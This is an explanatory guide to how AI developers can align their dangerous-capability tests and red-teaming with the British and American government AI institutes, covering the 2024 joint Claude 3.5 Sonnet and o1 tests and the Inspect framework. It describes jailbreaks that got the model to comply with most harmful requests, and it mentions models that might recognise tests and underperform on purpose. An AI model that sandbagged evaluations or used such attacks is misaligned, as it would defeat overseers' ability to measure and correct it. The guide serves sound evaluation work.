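# Aligning company AI evaluations and red-teaming with government AI safety institutes

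## What the government institutes test and what a company must bring

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Britain founded its institute in November 2023. The United States has one too, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan. Institute staff often test a model before its public release, usually with the developer's agreement. Developers also test their own models, but the two sets of results are comparable only if both sides measured the same thing under the same conditions. A company that wants an institute to run or check its tests therefore has to design them for that from the start.

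### Two institutes, neither of them a regulator

Britain's institute (UK AISI) began as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its remit covered weapons, cybercrime, biased outputs, damage to democracy, weak safeguards and the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its remit. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that it would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, while other programmes would handle bias and freedom of speech. He also told the institute to test models from anywhere, "open or closed", which includes models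 whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for anyone to download.

In July 2026, the prime minister broke up the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the ministry at the centre of British government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The AI Security Institute describes its job as helping governments understand the dangers of advanced AI scientifically.

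The American centre sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It too had "safety" in its original name, the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining in a Commerce Department statement of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the centre's main role stayed more or less the same. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". After that order, in autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence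 (CAISSI).

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. Its job also includes guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The office is very small, with a budget of $10 million a year (about an eighth of its British counterpart's), and it had no permanent leader when the Associated Press reported on it in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

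Neither body licenses models. British ministers wrote in 2023 that their institute "is not a regulator", would not declare any system safe and would take no responsibility for release decisions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote before its 2025 renaming, explains that the science was too young to support certification. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute also has no legal power to demand a model. In the US, NIST lists no power to certify a model or block its release, and the centre still had no statute of its own in June 2026, when a House committee advanced a bill to create one (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A company that advertises government testing can therefore tell customers that a government body examined its model, but not that the model passed.

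### Three words for testing

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers set it up to do its best. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for instance, testers hide a piece of text in a computer system, give the model software tools, and let it try to break in and find the text. A program can check the answer, so testers can repeat the exercise with little effort.

A safeguard evaluation measures how well refusals, filters and account controls prevent misuse. A tester might take a nerve agent request that the model normally refuses, disguise it as a chemistry lesson or a scene from a novel, and count how many of the disguised versions the model answers.

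Red-teaming is a method for testing either capabilities or safeguards. Authorised experts try to make the system fail so that the developer can fix it. British testers sometimes follow a set scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime. At other times they start from an open-ended goal ("make a lot of money" is the AI Security Institute's own example) and see how far they can get with the model's help.

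A refusal is a good result in a safeguard evaluation, but in a capability evaluation it prevents testers from learning what the model could have done. Developers therefore often supply a helpful-only model, a version with its refusals reduced or removed, for capability evaluations.

The AI Security Institute warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, and it was piloting a scheme in which quick tests trigger slower ones. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they turn up a worrying jump in ability, testers spend another week or two on manual work. Full expert red-teaming can take several weeks, especially if it includes an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with the model and with older tools such as internet search. The institute called these tiers an ideal and a work in progress. Still, a company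 that hands over its model ten days before launch leaves time for little more than the automated tests.

### Which risks the institutes and companies share

Many developers have published safety frameworks that name the capabilities too dangerous to release without extra protection and promise to test for them. METR, a research organisation that helped invent the idea, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The right-hand column of the table below shows how many of the twelve cover each risk. The British column draws on Kyle's letter and the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), and the American column draws on NIST's list of tasks.

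| Risk | UK AISI | American centre | Company policies (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tests for it | Tests for it | 11 |
| Cyber attack | Tests for it | Tests for it | 11 |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Tests for it | Does not name it | 8 |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Tests for it | Does not name it | 2 |
| Bias and discrimination | Dropped it in 2025 | Does not name it | 2 |

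Nearly everyone covers weapons and cyber attack. The third row is a looser category that includes models that copy themselves to new servers, automate AI research and so speed up the development of their successors, or resist human correction. Eight companies and UK AISI cover some part of this, but NIST's short list includes only risks it considers demonstrable. The list begins with "such as", so the centre could add others. A company that prepares only for the American centre could neglect the third row altogether.

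Bias and free speech fall outside both institutes' priorities, so a company has to look elsewhere for help with them. This can matter a lot for a company like the Canadian developer Cohere, whose policy covers malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code. The policy is the only one of the twelve that does not list biological or chemical weapons. UK AISI has relevant expertise on malware and child abuse but has stepped back from work on discrimination.

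### Six points to agree before testing

Besides agreeing on a list of risks, a company and an institute have to settle six things before the institute can run or check tests: the threat they are testing for, the access the institute gets, elicitation, the software and record format, security and confidentiality, and what happens to the findings.

"Biological weapons" is too vague a threat to test against. In the policies that METR excerpts, Anthropic's threshold is significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices compared with the tools they had in 2021. Microsoft's "high" level includes helping a specialist with a doctorate to develop a novel weapon. One model could meet one of these thresholds but not another, and two honest reports on it would then disagree. The company and the institute need to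 write down who the attacker is, what he wants to do and how far he would get without the model. When the threat is an inexperienced person, the AI Security Institute says the test prompts should read as though such a person had typed them.

Access covers which version of the model the institute receives, when it arrives, and what testers may do to it. NIST's May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It added that developers frequently provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If an institute receives only the finished product and it fails to help with an attack, testers may struggle to tell whether the model or its safeguards were responsible. The parties also need to decide when to test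 again, because adding new tools or web search, or letting customers retrain the model, can change the result after release.

Elicitation is the work testers do to bring out a model's full ability, including choosing prompts and settings, adding training, connecting tools and setting the computing budget. Two teams that put in different amounts of effort will get different scores from the same model, even if neither makes a mistake. UK AISI admitted in its *Early lessons* that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker would. Testers will instead overestimate a model if they tune their prompts on the same tasks they later score, so they should keep separate tasks for tuning and scoring. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison promise full elicitation. Elicitation is probably the point on which a smaller company's results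 are easiest to dismiss.

A company's choice of testing software determines whether it can give an institute a test to run or only a score. UK AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a free framework it built, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it too. The company should also keep its grading rules and the transcripts, which are full records of a model's messages and actions in each run. UK AISI has language models grade open-ended answers against rubrics that experts write, and it calibrates those graders on scores from human experts. A company with a different grader may well give the same answers different scores.

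The company wants to protect its unreleased model and trade secrets, and the government has knowledge about weapons and hostile groups that it will not share with the company. In 2023, British ministers gave this as a reason why only governments can run some national security tests. CAISI's 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. A company should therefore expect to hear some conclusions without seeing the questions behind them, which makes it more important that outsiders can check everything else. The parties also have to agree on the sandbox, the isolated computing environment that stops a model under test from reaching outside systems.

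Neither institute can order a company to fix the flaws it finds. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements", and the UK government says that developers use its institute's results to strengthen their safeguards. Results also reach people outside the company that supplied the model. CAISI convenes a taskforce on national security testing, TRAINS, which according to NIST had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, and UK AISI's founding paper provides for sharing results with regulators and other governments. Before testing starts, a company should know who will read the report, whether the institute may publish it, and how much time the company will have to fix a flaw first.

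Each of the ten cases ahead shows one or more of these points at work.

### Companies close to the frontier

A frontier-adjacent company develops models that are close behind the most capable ones, or that match them in only one risky domain. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai are examples. The AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed about as well on cyber tests as closed frontier models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Magic, which plans to build frontier coding models, would be a single-domain example if it succeeds.

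These companies can sometimes test with less work. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out a sequence that begins by comparing a new model with an older one that its developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model consistently scores lower, the developer can usually stop there. If it does not, the developer tests for a specific skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts think holds attackers back. In the most demanding step, novices work through a harmless simulation of a large part of the attack, with and without the model's help.

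Comparison is reasonable for a model that is weaker in every subject, but poorly suited to one that is strong in a single dangerous subject. The Forum acknowledges that a model with new abilities in laboratory work may need thorough assessment even if its general scores are modest, and UK AISI has found that results vary greatly between areas of cyber work. The Forum also lets a company argue that its model is no more capable than an existing one and will carry the same safeguards. That argument is harder to make for developers who publish their weights, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards.

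A frontier-adjacent company also cannot count on an institute to find problems in its models. In its first year, UK AISI chose models to test that looked likely to match or beat the best, judging partly by the computing power used to train them. It acknowledged that this could miss other models that pose a risk.

### Is this compliance in advance?

Nobody can make such a company accept an institute's tests. One reason it might still adopt the institutes' methods is pre-compliance, which means adopting them now because it expects customers or legislators to require them later.

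The falsifiable version of the claim is that companies adopt institute-style testing before they have to, and that later laws and contracts require substantially the same tests, records or access, so the early work counts towards compliance. The claim fails if the new rules omit this kind of testing or require something quite different, or if companies can abandon the practice without losing customers or legal standing. Motive is harder to establish. A company may test because it fears what its own product could do, and legislators may later copy industry practice. That company would be just as well prepared for the rules, but it would not have been testing to comply with them in advance.

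The history of the safety frameworks supports the claim as far as timing goes. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, and METR can now point to passages in European guidance and Californian law that call for much the same capability thresholds. The history also shows that a promise is weak when companies have no duty to keep it. Twenty companies had committed to publishing a framework, but by December 2025 METR could find only twelve.

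Britain has not yet imposed the duty on companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that UK AISI help set requirements for government purchasing and that an accreditation body certify the firms that do the testing. In late 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction and promised details of new international standards. But in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he still only asked companies to be transparent and offered UK AISI's help in evaluating their models.

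## The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason at length before answering. The institutes published detailed reports on both models, which gave outsiders their first close look at how two governments test a model together.

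The institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models together. According to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, their agreement also covered sharing research and access to models, and exchanging expert staff. Before Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, UK AISI tested it alone and passed the results to the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as the American centre was then called. Anthropic disclosed this in a short model card, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes. By the autumn, both institutes were testing the same model before its release.

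### How the institutes ran the tests

Each institute ran its own tests on an early copy of each model, and the two worked together on methods and interpreting the results. They describe their testing time only as a "limited period of access" in both the Claude report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and the o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They gave each developer their initial findings before launch and published the full reports afterwards, on 19 November for Claude and 18 December for o1.

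The methods they describe involve only ordinary querying. A program sent the model its task, a list of software tools and a record of everything the model had done so far. The model replied with a command, and the program ran it in a sandbox and included the output in the next message. This continued until the model finished or ran out of messages.

Before running the scored tasks, staff tested the model on separate practice tasks to find failures unrelated to its ability, then fixed the prompts and software. o1 needed a second round of fixes because the early copy had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI changed their prompts, added simple ways to recover from errors and ran the full set again.

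To test the models' ability to carry out cyber attacks, UK AISI used 47 capture-the-flag tasks. Fifteen came from a public competition, and experts wrote the other 32 privately, so the models were less likely to have seen them in training. Reviewers rated each task by the skill it demands. The lowest level is a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and the next is an apprentice with one to three years in the field. US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 tasks from four competitions. It gave each model ten attempts at every task and stopped each attempt after 100 messages. A company that had US AISI's bug fixes could rerun the American tasks, but not the private British ones.

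To test AI development, US AISI used MLAgentBench, in which a model has to improve another AI model, such as one that identifies sea creatures in underwater photographs. A score of zero means no improvement, and 100% matches the best human result. UK AISI used 14 families of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, just over half of them adapted from METR.

For biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark on practical laboratory research that includes human expert scores for comparison. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings. The Claude report also covers safeguards, which the o1 report leaves out.

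### What the models could do

The table below shows the main scores. The upgraded Claude has two columns because the institutes retested it in December as a reference for o1. The ± figures are one standard error, which mostly reflects how much the average might have changed if the testers had picked other tasks of the same kind.

| Test | Claude, November | Claude, December | o1, December |
|---|---|---|---|
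| Cybench, solved at least once in ten attempts | 32.5% | 35.0 ± 7.6% | 45.0 ± 8.0% |
| Cybench, average single attempt | 26.5 ± 6.6% | 29.8 ± 6.9% | 34.5 ± 7.1% |
| UK AISI cyber, non-expert level, ten attempts | 90% | 90% | 79% |
| UK AISI cyber, apprentice level, ten attempts | 36% | 46% | 46% in the summary, 36% in the body |
| MLAgentBench average | 57.3 ± 7.3% | 48.6 ± 6.1% | 47.7 ± 4.0% |
| UK AISI software engineering, single attempt | 66% | 67% | 50% |

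In November, US AISI and UK AISI compared the upgraded Claude with its predecessor, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and, in some tests, with o1-preview, an early version of o1. The upgraded Claude was roughly level with the best of them on cyber attack. On Cybench the gap was smaller than the measurement error, and on UK AISI's apprentice tasks the upgraded Claude solved 36% against its predecessor's 29%, a difference of one task out of 14. The institutes had also tuned their software mainly for the two Claude models to avoid underestimating the new one, which makes the comparison with OpenAI's models less fair.

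o1 did better on Cybench. It solved every task that any of the other models had solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them had. The best reference model solved 35%, so even this lead is not large compared with the uncertainty. US AISI and UK AISI had cyber specialists from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and judge how realistic the tasks were. Few companies could find reviewers like that on their own.

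UK AISI testers also guided Claude through some of the tasks it had failed alone, to find out why it had failed. In one, Claude spotted two of the three security holes but could not exploit the cryptographic flaw at the centre of the task, even with hints. In another, testers gave it the right method and part of the code, and it still could not write a working attack. Guiding a model in this way can help show whether it lacks the skill or may have scored zero on an automated test only because it misunderstood the instructions.

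The biology results depended heavily on tools. Without them, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on everything except reading tables. US AISI and UK AISI report that with a programming tool and some standard software for analysing DNA, it slightly outscored the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

Scores also depended on the format of the questions. When US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that models had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, most scores fell. Some of o1's wrong answers were close, such as 380 where the answer key had 379. US AISI and UK AISI were still unsure how any of these scores would translate into real-world risk, because nobody had yet measured whether the model helped people do relevant work in a laboratory.

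The clearest results came from the safeguard tests. UK AISI tested the new Claude with an attack prompt it had written for the older one, without changing it. The new model complied with 78% of harmful requests from one public set on the first try, and with 98% when testers tried five times. The attack barely affected the model's score on hard science questions, so it probably didn't make the answers worse. Both institutes used a language model to judge compliance and checked samples of its verdicts by hand. US AISI also got the model to comply with most harmful requests with variants of publicly known attacks. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had similar weaknesses.

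### One model, two sets of scores

Anthropic and the institutes agree on the basic facts of the Claude test. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* says that both institutes tested the model before release and that METR assessed it separately. The institutes published their detailed scores four weeks after the launch.

The institutes tested a slightly different version of o1 from the one OpenAI released. It lacked some of the protections planned for the public version and had the problems with tools described above. US AISI and UK AISI declined to make any claim about other versions. OpenAI's scores for the finished model could therefore differ from theirs even if neither side made a mistake.

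The December retest of Claude shows how easily scores can change even when the same institutes do the testing. Claude's MLAgentBench average fell from 57% to 49%, and its predecessor's fell from 46% to 30%. Between the two tests, US AISI raised the message limit from 60 to 100, cut the running time allowed for the model's tools from up to ten hours to two, and doubled the number of attempts. The December results also omit one of the nine tasks, predicting house prices, but removing it from the November average makes almost no difference.

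The shorter running time is a plausible cause of the drop, because improving an AI model usually requires training it repeatedly. But US AISI did not test that explanation, and some of the change may be due to chance. On UK AISI's apprentice tasks, the same Claude model improved from 36% in November (five of 14 tasks) to 46% in December (six of 13), a difference of one solved task.

To explain differences like these, a company needs to keep:

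- the exact model version, and the service through which testers reached it;
- the list of tasks, with any corrections;
- the prompts, tools and grading rules;
- the limits on attempts, messages and running time;
- the transcripts, with technical faults marked separately from the model's own failures.

UK AISI had trouble with the last of these in November, when it found that some runs were labelled only "incomplete", so it could not always tell whether the model or the software had failed. Results for individual tasks also help, because another tester can use them to find exactly where two runs disagree. US AISI and UK AISI published a score for each Cybench task, but they published mostly averages for the British cyber tasks, so an outsider cannot tell which of o1's two apprentice scores is correct.

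### Levels of access

A month before the first joint report, the AI Security Institute set out what it thought outside testers needed. It asked for a helpful-only model, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and a way to fine-tune the model (train it further on the tester's own examples). It also wanted regular technical discussions with the company's staff and to see the company's internal results, so it could check its own results against them.

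*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) turns requests like these into three levels of access. At AL1, testers can only put questions to the model and read its answers, though they may do this with several versions of it. AL2 adds fine-tuning and a limited view of the model's internal workings, and AL3 gives full access to them. The table lists the main kinds of access and the level at which each begins.

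| Access | Level | What testers gain | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | AL1 | They can find obvious dangers and weaknesses before release | Little, but refusals may hide what the model can do |
| Helpful-only model, filters off | AL1 | They can tell inability from refusal | A dishonest tester could use it for an attack |
| Reasoning traces (the model's written working) | AL1 | They can see why it failed or refused | Little more than with the ordinary interface |
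| Fine-tuning | AL2 | They can bring out hidden abilities | Training data or ways round safeguards could leak |
| Full internals | AL3 | They can find behaviour that questions alone miss | Someone could reconstruct parts of the model, or even its weights |
| Internal documents | Brief statements at AL1, full reports at AL3 | They can check the company's claims and find its blind spots | Trade secrets or details of safeguards could leak |

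Even the third level does not require a company to hand over its weights. Testers can examine the model's internals through an interface while the model stays on the company's servers, or they can work at the company's offices.

Limited access makes testers more likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative). They can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so the result depends on which ones they think of. Charnock and colleagues cite research on openly available models in which fine-tuning and changes to the models' internals uncovered abilities that ordinary prompting had missed. They found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with full internal access, so the benefits for closed models are still uncertain.

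Outsiders also need to know what access the testers had, but for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, outsiders had to guess. The forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred that UK AISI had only the shallowest access, partly because Anthropic had described its techniques for getting around refusals as internal. That inference may be wrong, but Anthropic could have settled the question with one line in the model card.

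Wider access creates security risks. If testers can see the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word, they may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Supervising this access also takes time from staff who may be busy preparing a launch.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with accounts that expire, logs of what testers do, confidentiality agreements and one employee to coordinate the visit. They consider the second level feasible for frontier companies today. But much of their evidence comes from audits in other industries, and some of the newer privacy tools are still too slow or cumbersome for large models. A smaller company might reasonably start with a helpful-only model and reasoning traces, which cost relatively little and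 address the most common source of confusion.

Testers also need enough time to use the access they get. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 in 2025. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. This only partly supports the idea that companies that test voluntarily are complying with later rules in advance. The companies had already practised the kind of testing the code calls for, but on a timetable much too short to meet it.

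To cope with short testing windows, the AI Security Institute designs its experiments, has them reviewed and drafts the report before it receives the model, so that staff can start testing at once. Companies can do the same without anyone's permission. The institute has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, though nobody has settled how similar the two would have to be.

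### Cyber tests in 2026

Most of the 2024 cyber tasks were easy. Only two of UK AISI's 47 tasks reached expert level, and none required the skills of a government hacking team. Neither Claude nor o1 completed any apprentice-level task that tested planning and carrying out a longer attack. US AISI and UK AISI called for harder and more realistic tests as models improved.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, put the average success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024. As models solve more of these tasks, they become less useful for measuring further progress. UK AISI has also tested models on longer exercises.

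It built two cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long series of steps to complete an attack, and ran seven models on them early in 2026. A capture-the-flag task usually tests one or two skills at a time, while a range also tests whether a model can use what it learned in one step to take the next. This is closer to what a real attacker has to do, although the networks are still simulated.

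In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, showed continued improvement on capture-the-flag tasks and "significant improvement" on the multi-step simulations. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which followed soon afterwards, was among the strongest models UK AISI had tested on cyber tasks and the second to complete one of the simulations from beginning to end. Less than 18 months earlier, o1 had failed every apprentice-level task of this kind.

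In 2024, US AISI found that doubling Claude's limit from 50 messages to 100 raised its Cybench score by less than one percentage point, and suggested that a higher limit would make only a modest difference. But o1 kept solving more tasks as it used more messages. Newer work also casts doubt on the 2024 result. In 2026, UK AISI reported that raising compute limits changes both how capable agents appear and how fast the frontier seems to be moving. A company that copied the 2024 settings today could therefore seriously underestimate its own model.

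### What a short test can show

Some critics think no amount of extra testing would be enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, because better prompts, more training or new tools might bring out an ability the testers missed. Their best example is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type in a cyber benchmark. When other researchers gave the same model better software to work with, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

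They are even more pessimistic about models that might act against their developers. Such a model could recognise a test and do badly on purpose, or use abilities that no human tester had thought to look for. Fine-tuning may bring out a hidden skill when people have examples to train on, but it helps little with an attack that nobody has invented yet.

The institutes concede most of this, and in both reports they warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe or ready for release. In the December report they added that UK AISI could not assess the upper limit of o1's cyber capabilities in the time it had, and that they expected users to find ways to make the model perform better than it had in the tests.

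They argue that testing is still worthwhile because it gives developers and governments information they would otherwise lack. The AI Security Institute says outside tests let someone without a commercial interest check a company's claims, help developers strengthen their safeguards and warn governments about new dangers. The Claude test did at least some of this. The institute needed only a few attacks to show that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person, and Anthropic heard the initial findings before launch. Even a short test is valuable if it finds a weakness, but a company should be careful about advertising a test that finds nothing.

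How much weight such a failure deserves depends partly on the likely attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that, in principle, testers could rule out some kinds of misuse if they were better than any likely attacker at getting dangerous help from the model. Access to a helpful-only model and fine-tuning can give testers that advantage, but only while attackers lack the same access. If the company publishes the weights, or someone steals them, attackers can experiment for as long as they like. A developer that plans to publish its weights therefore has more reason than most to give an institute wide access and plenty of time beforehand.

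## Inspect: running company tests on the British institute's software

US AISI never established why Claude's score on one test dropped in the December 2024 retest. A company that asks an institute to repeat its tests can end up with a similar unexplained difference, especially if its test code works only on its own computers. Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, gives both sides a common format for writing the test and recording what happened.

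UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs, which was founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire. A companion library, Inspect Evals, followed that November and now has more than 200 ready-made tests of coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. Anyone can download both. A company can also use Inspect to run its own tests, which is more useful for working with an institute.

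### Converting 50 cyber-defence exercises

Suppose a company has written 50 exercises in its own test code. Each exercise gives a model a copy of a small office server after a simulated break-in. In 35 of them, the model has to name the account the intruder used. In the other 15, it has to close the security hole without taking the office website offline.

In Inspect, the exercises form a dataset, and each exercise is a sample. UK AISI's *Inspect* guide describes a sample's two basic parts: an input, which is the instruction to the model, and a target, which is the correct answer or guidance for a grader. A sample can also include files, such as the server's login records, and a script that prepares the server before the model starts. The company should give every sample a permanent name like "defence-017", because the numbers Inspect assigns automatically will no longer match the same samples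 if someone reorders the list. It should also set aside ten exercises for tuning its prompts and score the model only on the other 40.

The solver produces the answers. In a quiz, it may send each question to the model once. These exercises need an agent, a program that passes commands and results back and forth, as in the 2024 joint tests. Inspect has a built-in agent and can also run outside ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The company could connect its own agent, which may suit its model better, but an institute comparing the model with others would then have to work out how much of the score came from the agent. Running the ten practice exercises with both the built-in agent and the company's would give a rough estimate.

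The agent needs tools, which here are a command line and Python. Inspect runs the tools' commands in a sandbox, usually a Docker container, and creates a new sandbox for each sample. Inspect itself runs outside the sandbox and sends commands in.

A company that moves old test code to Inspect should check the network settings. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing* guide, Inspect normally writes a Docker configuration that cuts the container off from the network. If the company supplies its own configuration, that replaces Inspect's completely, and Docker allows outgoing internet access by default, so the company could connect the model to the internet by accident. The company should also check any custom tools, because their code runs outside the container except where the programmer has explicitly sent work into it.

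The scorer marks the result. For the 35 questions about the intruder's account, a text comparison is enough. Inspect's "includes" scorer passes any submission that contains the right answer, so a model that listed every account on the server would get full marks. The company should instead ask for one name and require an exact match. For the 15 repair exercises, the scorer can run commands in the sandbox after the model has finished, to check that the hole is closed and the website still loads.

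If the company later adds exercises with long written answers, it can have a language model grade them. By default, Inspect uses the model under test as the grader, so the company should specify a different one.

### Repeated runs and limits

A model may solve an exercise on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the company should run each exercise several times. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study in which nine models attempted each task ten times, for a total of 6,390 runs.

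Inspect can combine repeated attempts in different ways, and the choice can change the headline figure a lot. Suppose the company runs each of its 40 scored exercises five times, and the model solves 12 of them every time, 20 of them once and the rest never. The model has succeeded in 80 of 200 runs, an average of 40%, but it has solved 32 of the 40 exercises at least once, which is 80%. Both figures are correct, so an institute needs to know which one it has been given before comparing it with its own results.

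The company also has to decide when to stop a run. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* guide covers caps on time, messages, cost and tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write). When a run reaches a cap, Inspect stops it and still scores it, nearly always as a failure. A cap that is too low therefore makes the model look less capable than it is.

UK AISI studied compute limits on cyber, mathematics and healthcare tasks and found this problem especially in newer models. A company should report how many runs hit a limit and repeat at least some of those runs with a higher limit.

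Higher limits cost money. With a cap of $2 a run, the company's 200 runs would cost at most about $400. Irregular, an AI security company that has worked with UK AISI, proposes measuring cost per success, which UK AISI explains as the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If the company spent the full $400 and got 80 successes, each would cost $5. If doubling the budget produced only ten more, each extra success would cost $40. The company might reasonably stop there for a defence exercise, but a tester worried about well-funded attackers might keep going.

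Time limits can make a rerun look worse for reasons unrelated to the model. If an institute has a slower or busier connection, more of its runs will reach a limit measured by the clock. Inspect can instead limit working time, which excludes most of the time a run spends waiting. The working time it records can be too low, so UK AISI advises also setting a longer clock limit.

### What an institute needs for a rerun

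Inspect writes a log file for every test. The reference guide UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists what goes into it, including:

- the model's name and settings, and the task's own settings;
- the names of the samples, the sandbox type, the limits and the number of repeats;
- the versions of the software packages;
- the exact saved version of the company's test code, with a warning if anybody had changed the code without saving a new version;
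- the messages, tool use, answer and score for each sample, along with any error or limit that ended the run.

The log records errors and limits separately, so a reader can tell a software crash from a model that ran out of time. UK AISI could not always make this distinction in the 2024 Claude tests. The log also records any switch to a different model during a run. Some providers pass a request to another model when the first one refuses it, and a tester who missed this could credit one model with another's work.

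By default, Inspect saves the raw requests and replies only for the first few calls to each model and for any calls that fail. A company that expects an institute to check its results should turn on full recording. One command then turns the log into a settings file, and another repeats the test with those settings, as UK AISI's *Log Files* guide shows.

The log lists an exercise's files but doesn't include them all, so the institute also needs the files themselves, the saved version of the test code, the container image (the template from which Docker builds each sandbox) and access to the same version of the model. A publisher may update an image without changing its name, so the company should identify each image by its digest, a code that belongs to one exact version. If the institute works on a machine with no internet connection, it can load the images beforehand and configure Inspect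 to use those copies.

A company may find a mistake after the test, such as a wrong answer in the key. If it corrects the score, Inspect keeps the original alongside the new score, the editor's name and the reason. This is good practice for honest corrections, but it doesn't protect against fraud because, as UK AISI warns, whoever writes a log controls everything in it. An institute can use the log to help find errors, but only a rerun can independently confirm the score.

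The institute also has to be careful, because when someone retries an unfinished test from its log, Inspect runs the code that the log names. A malicious log could therefore run harmful code on the tester's computer. UK AISI tells users to retry only logs they trust. An institute should review a company's code first and run it on a machine that holds nothing sensitive.

A full log also contains the questions and correct answers, so publishing one reveals the company's test. The company can instead release only the log's header, which has the settings and overall scores but not the individual samples. The header may include the internal addresses of the company's model server and code repository, which it should remove before release.

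For the 50 exercises, a sensible division would be:

| Item | Institute | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ten practice exercises, with answers | Yes | Yes |
| 40 scored exercises, with answers | Yes, in confidence | No |
| Test code and container images | Yes, in confidence | Only for the practice exercises |
| Logs | Complete, in confidence | Checked headers only |
| Real customer data and passwords | No | No |

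The last row may take some work. If the company built its exercises from real incidents, it should replace the customers' names and login records with invented ones before anyone outside sees the exercises.

### The Engineering Playbook

Inspect still needs computers to run on, somewhere safe to put untrusted code and a way to control spending. In June 2026, UK AISI published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems it has built for this over two years. The guide has five layers:

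- *Evaluate* covers writing and running tests that other people can reproduce, mainly with Inspect.
- *Isolate* covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier tests.
- *Connect* sits between researchers and the companies whose models they call, so that an organisation can check who used which model and control the cost.
- *Run* provides the researcher's working platform, including the machine, data and computing power.
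- *Scale* provides supercomputer-level capacity for hosting the largest models with published weights.

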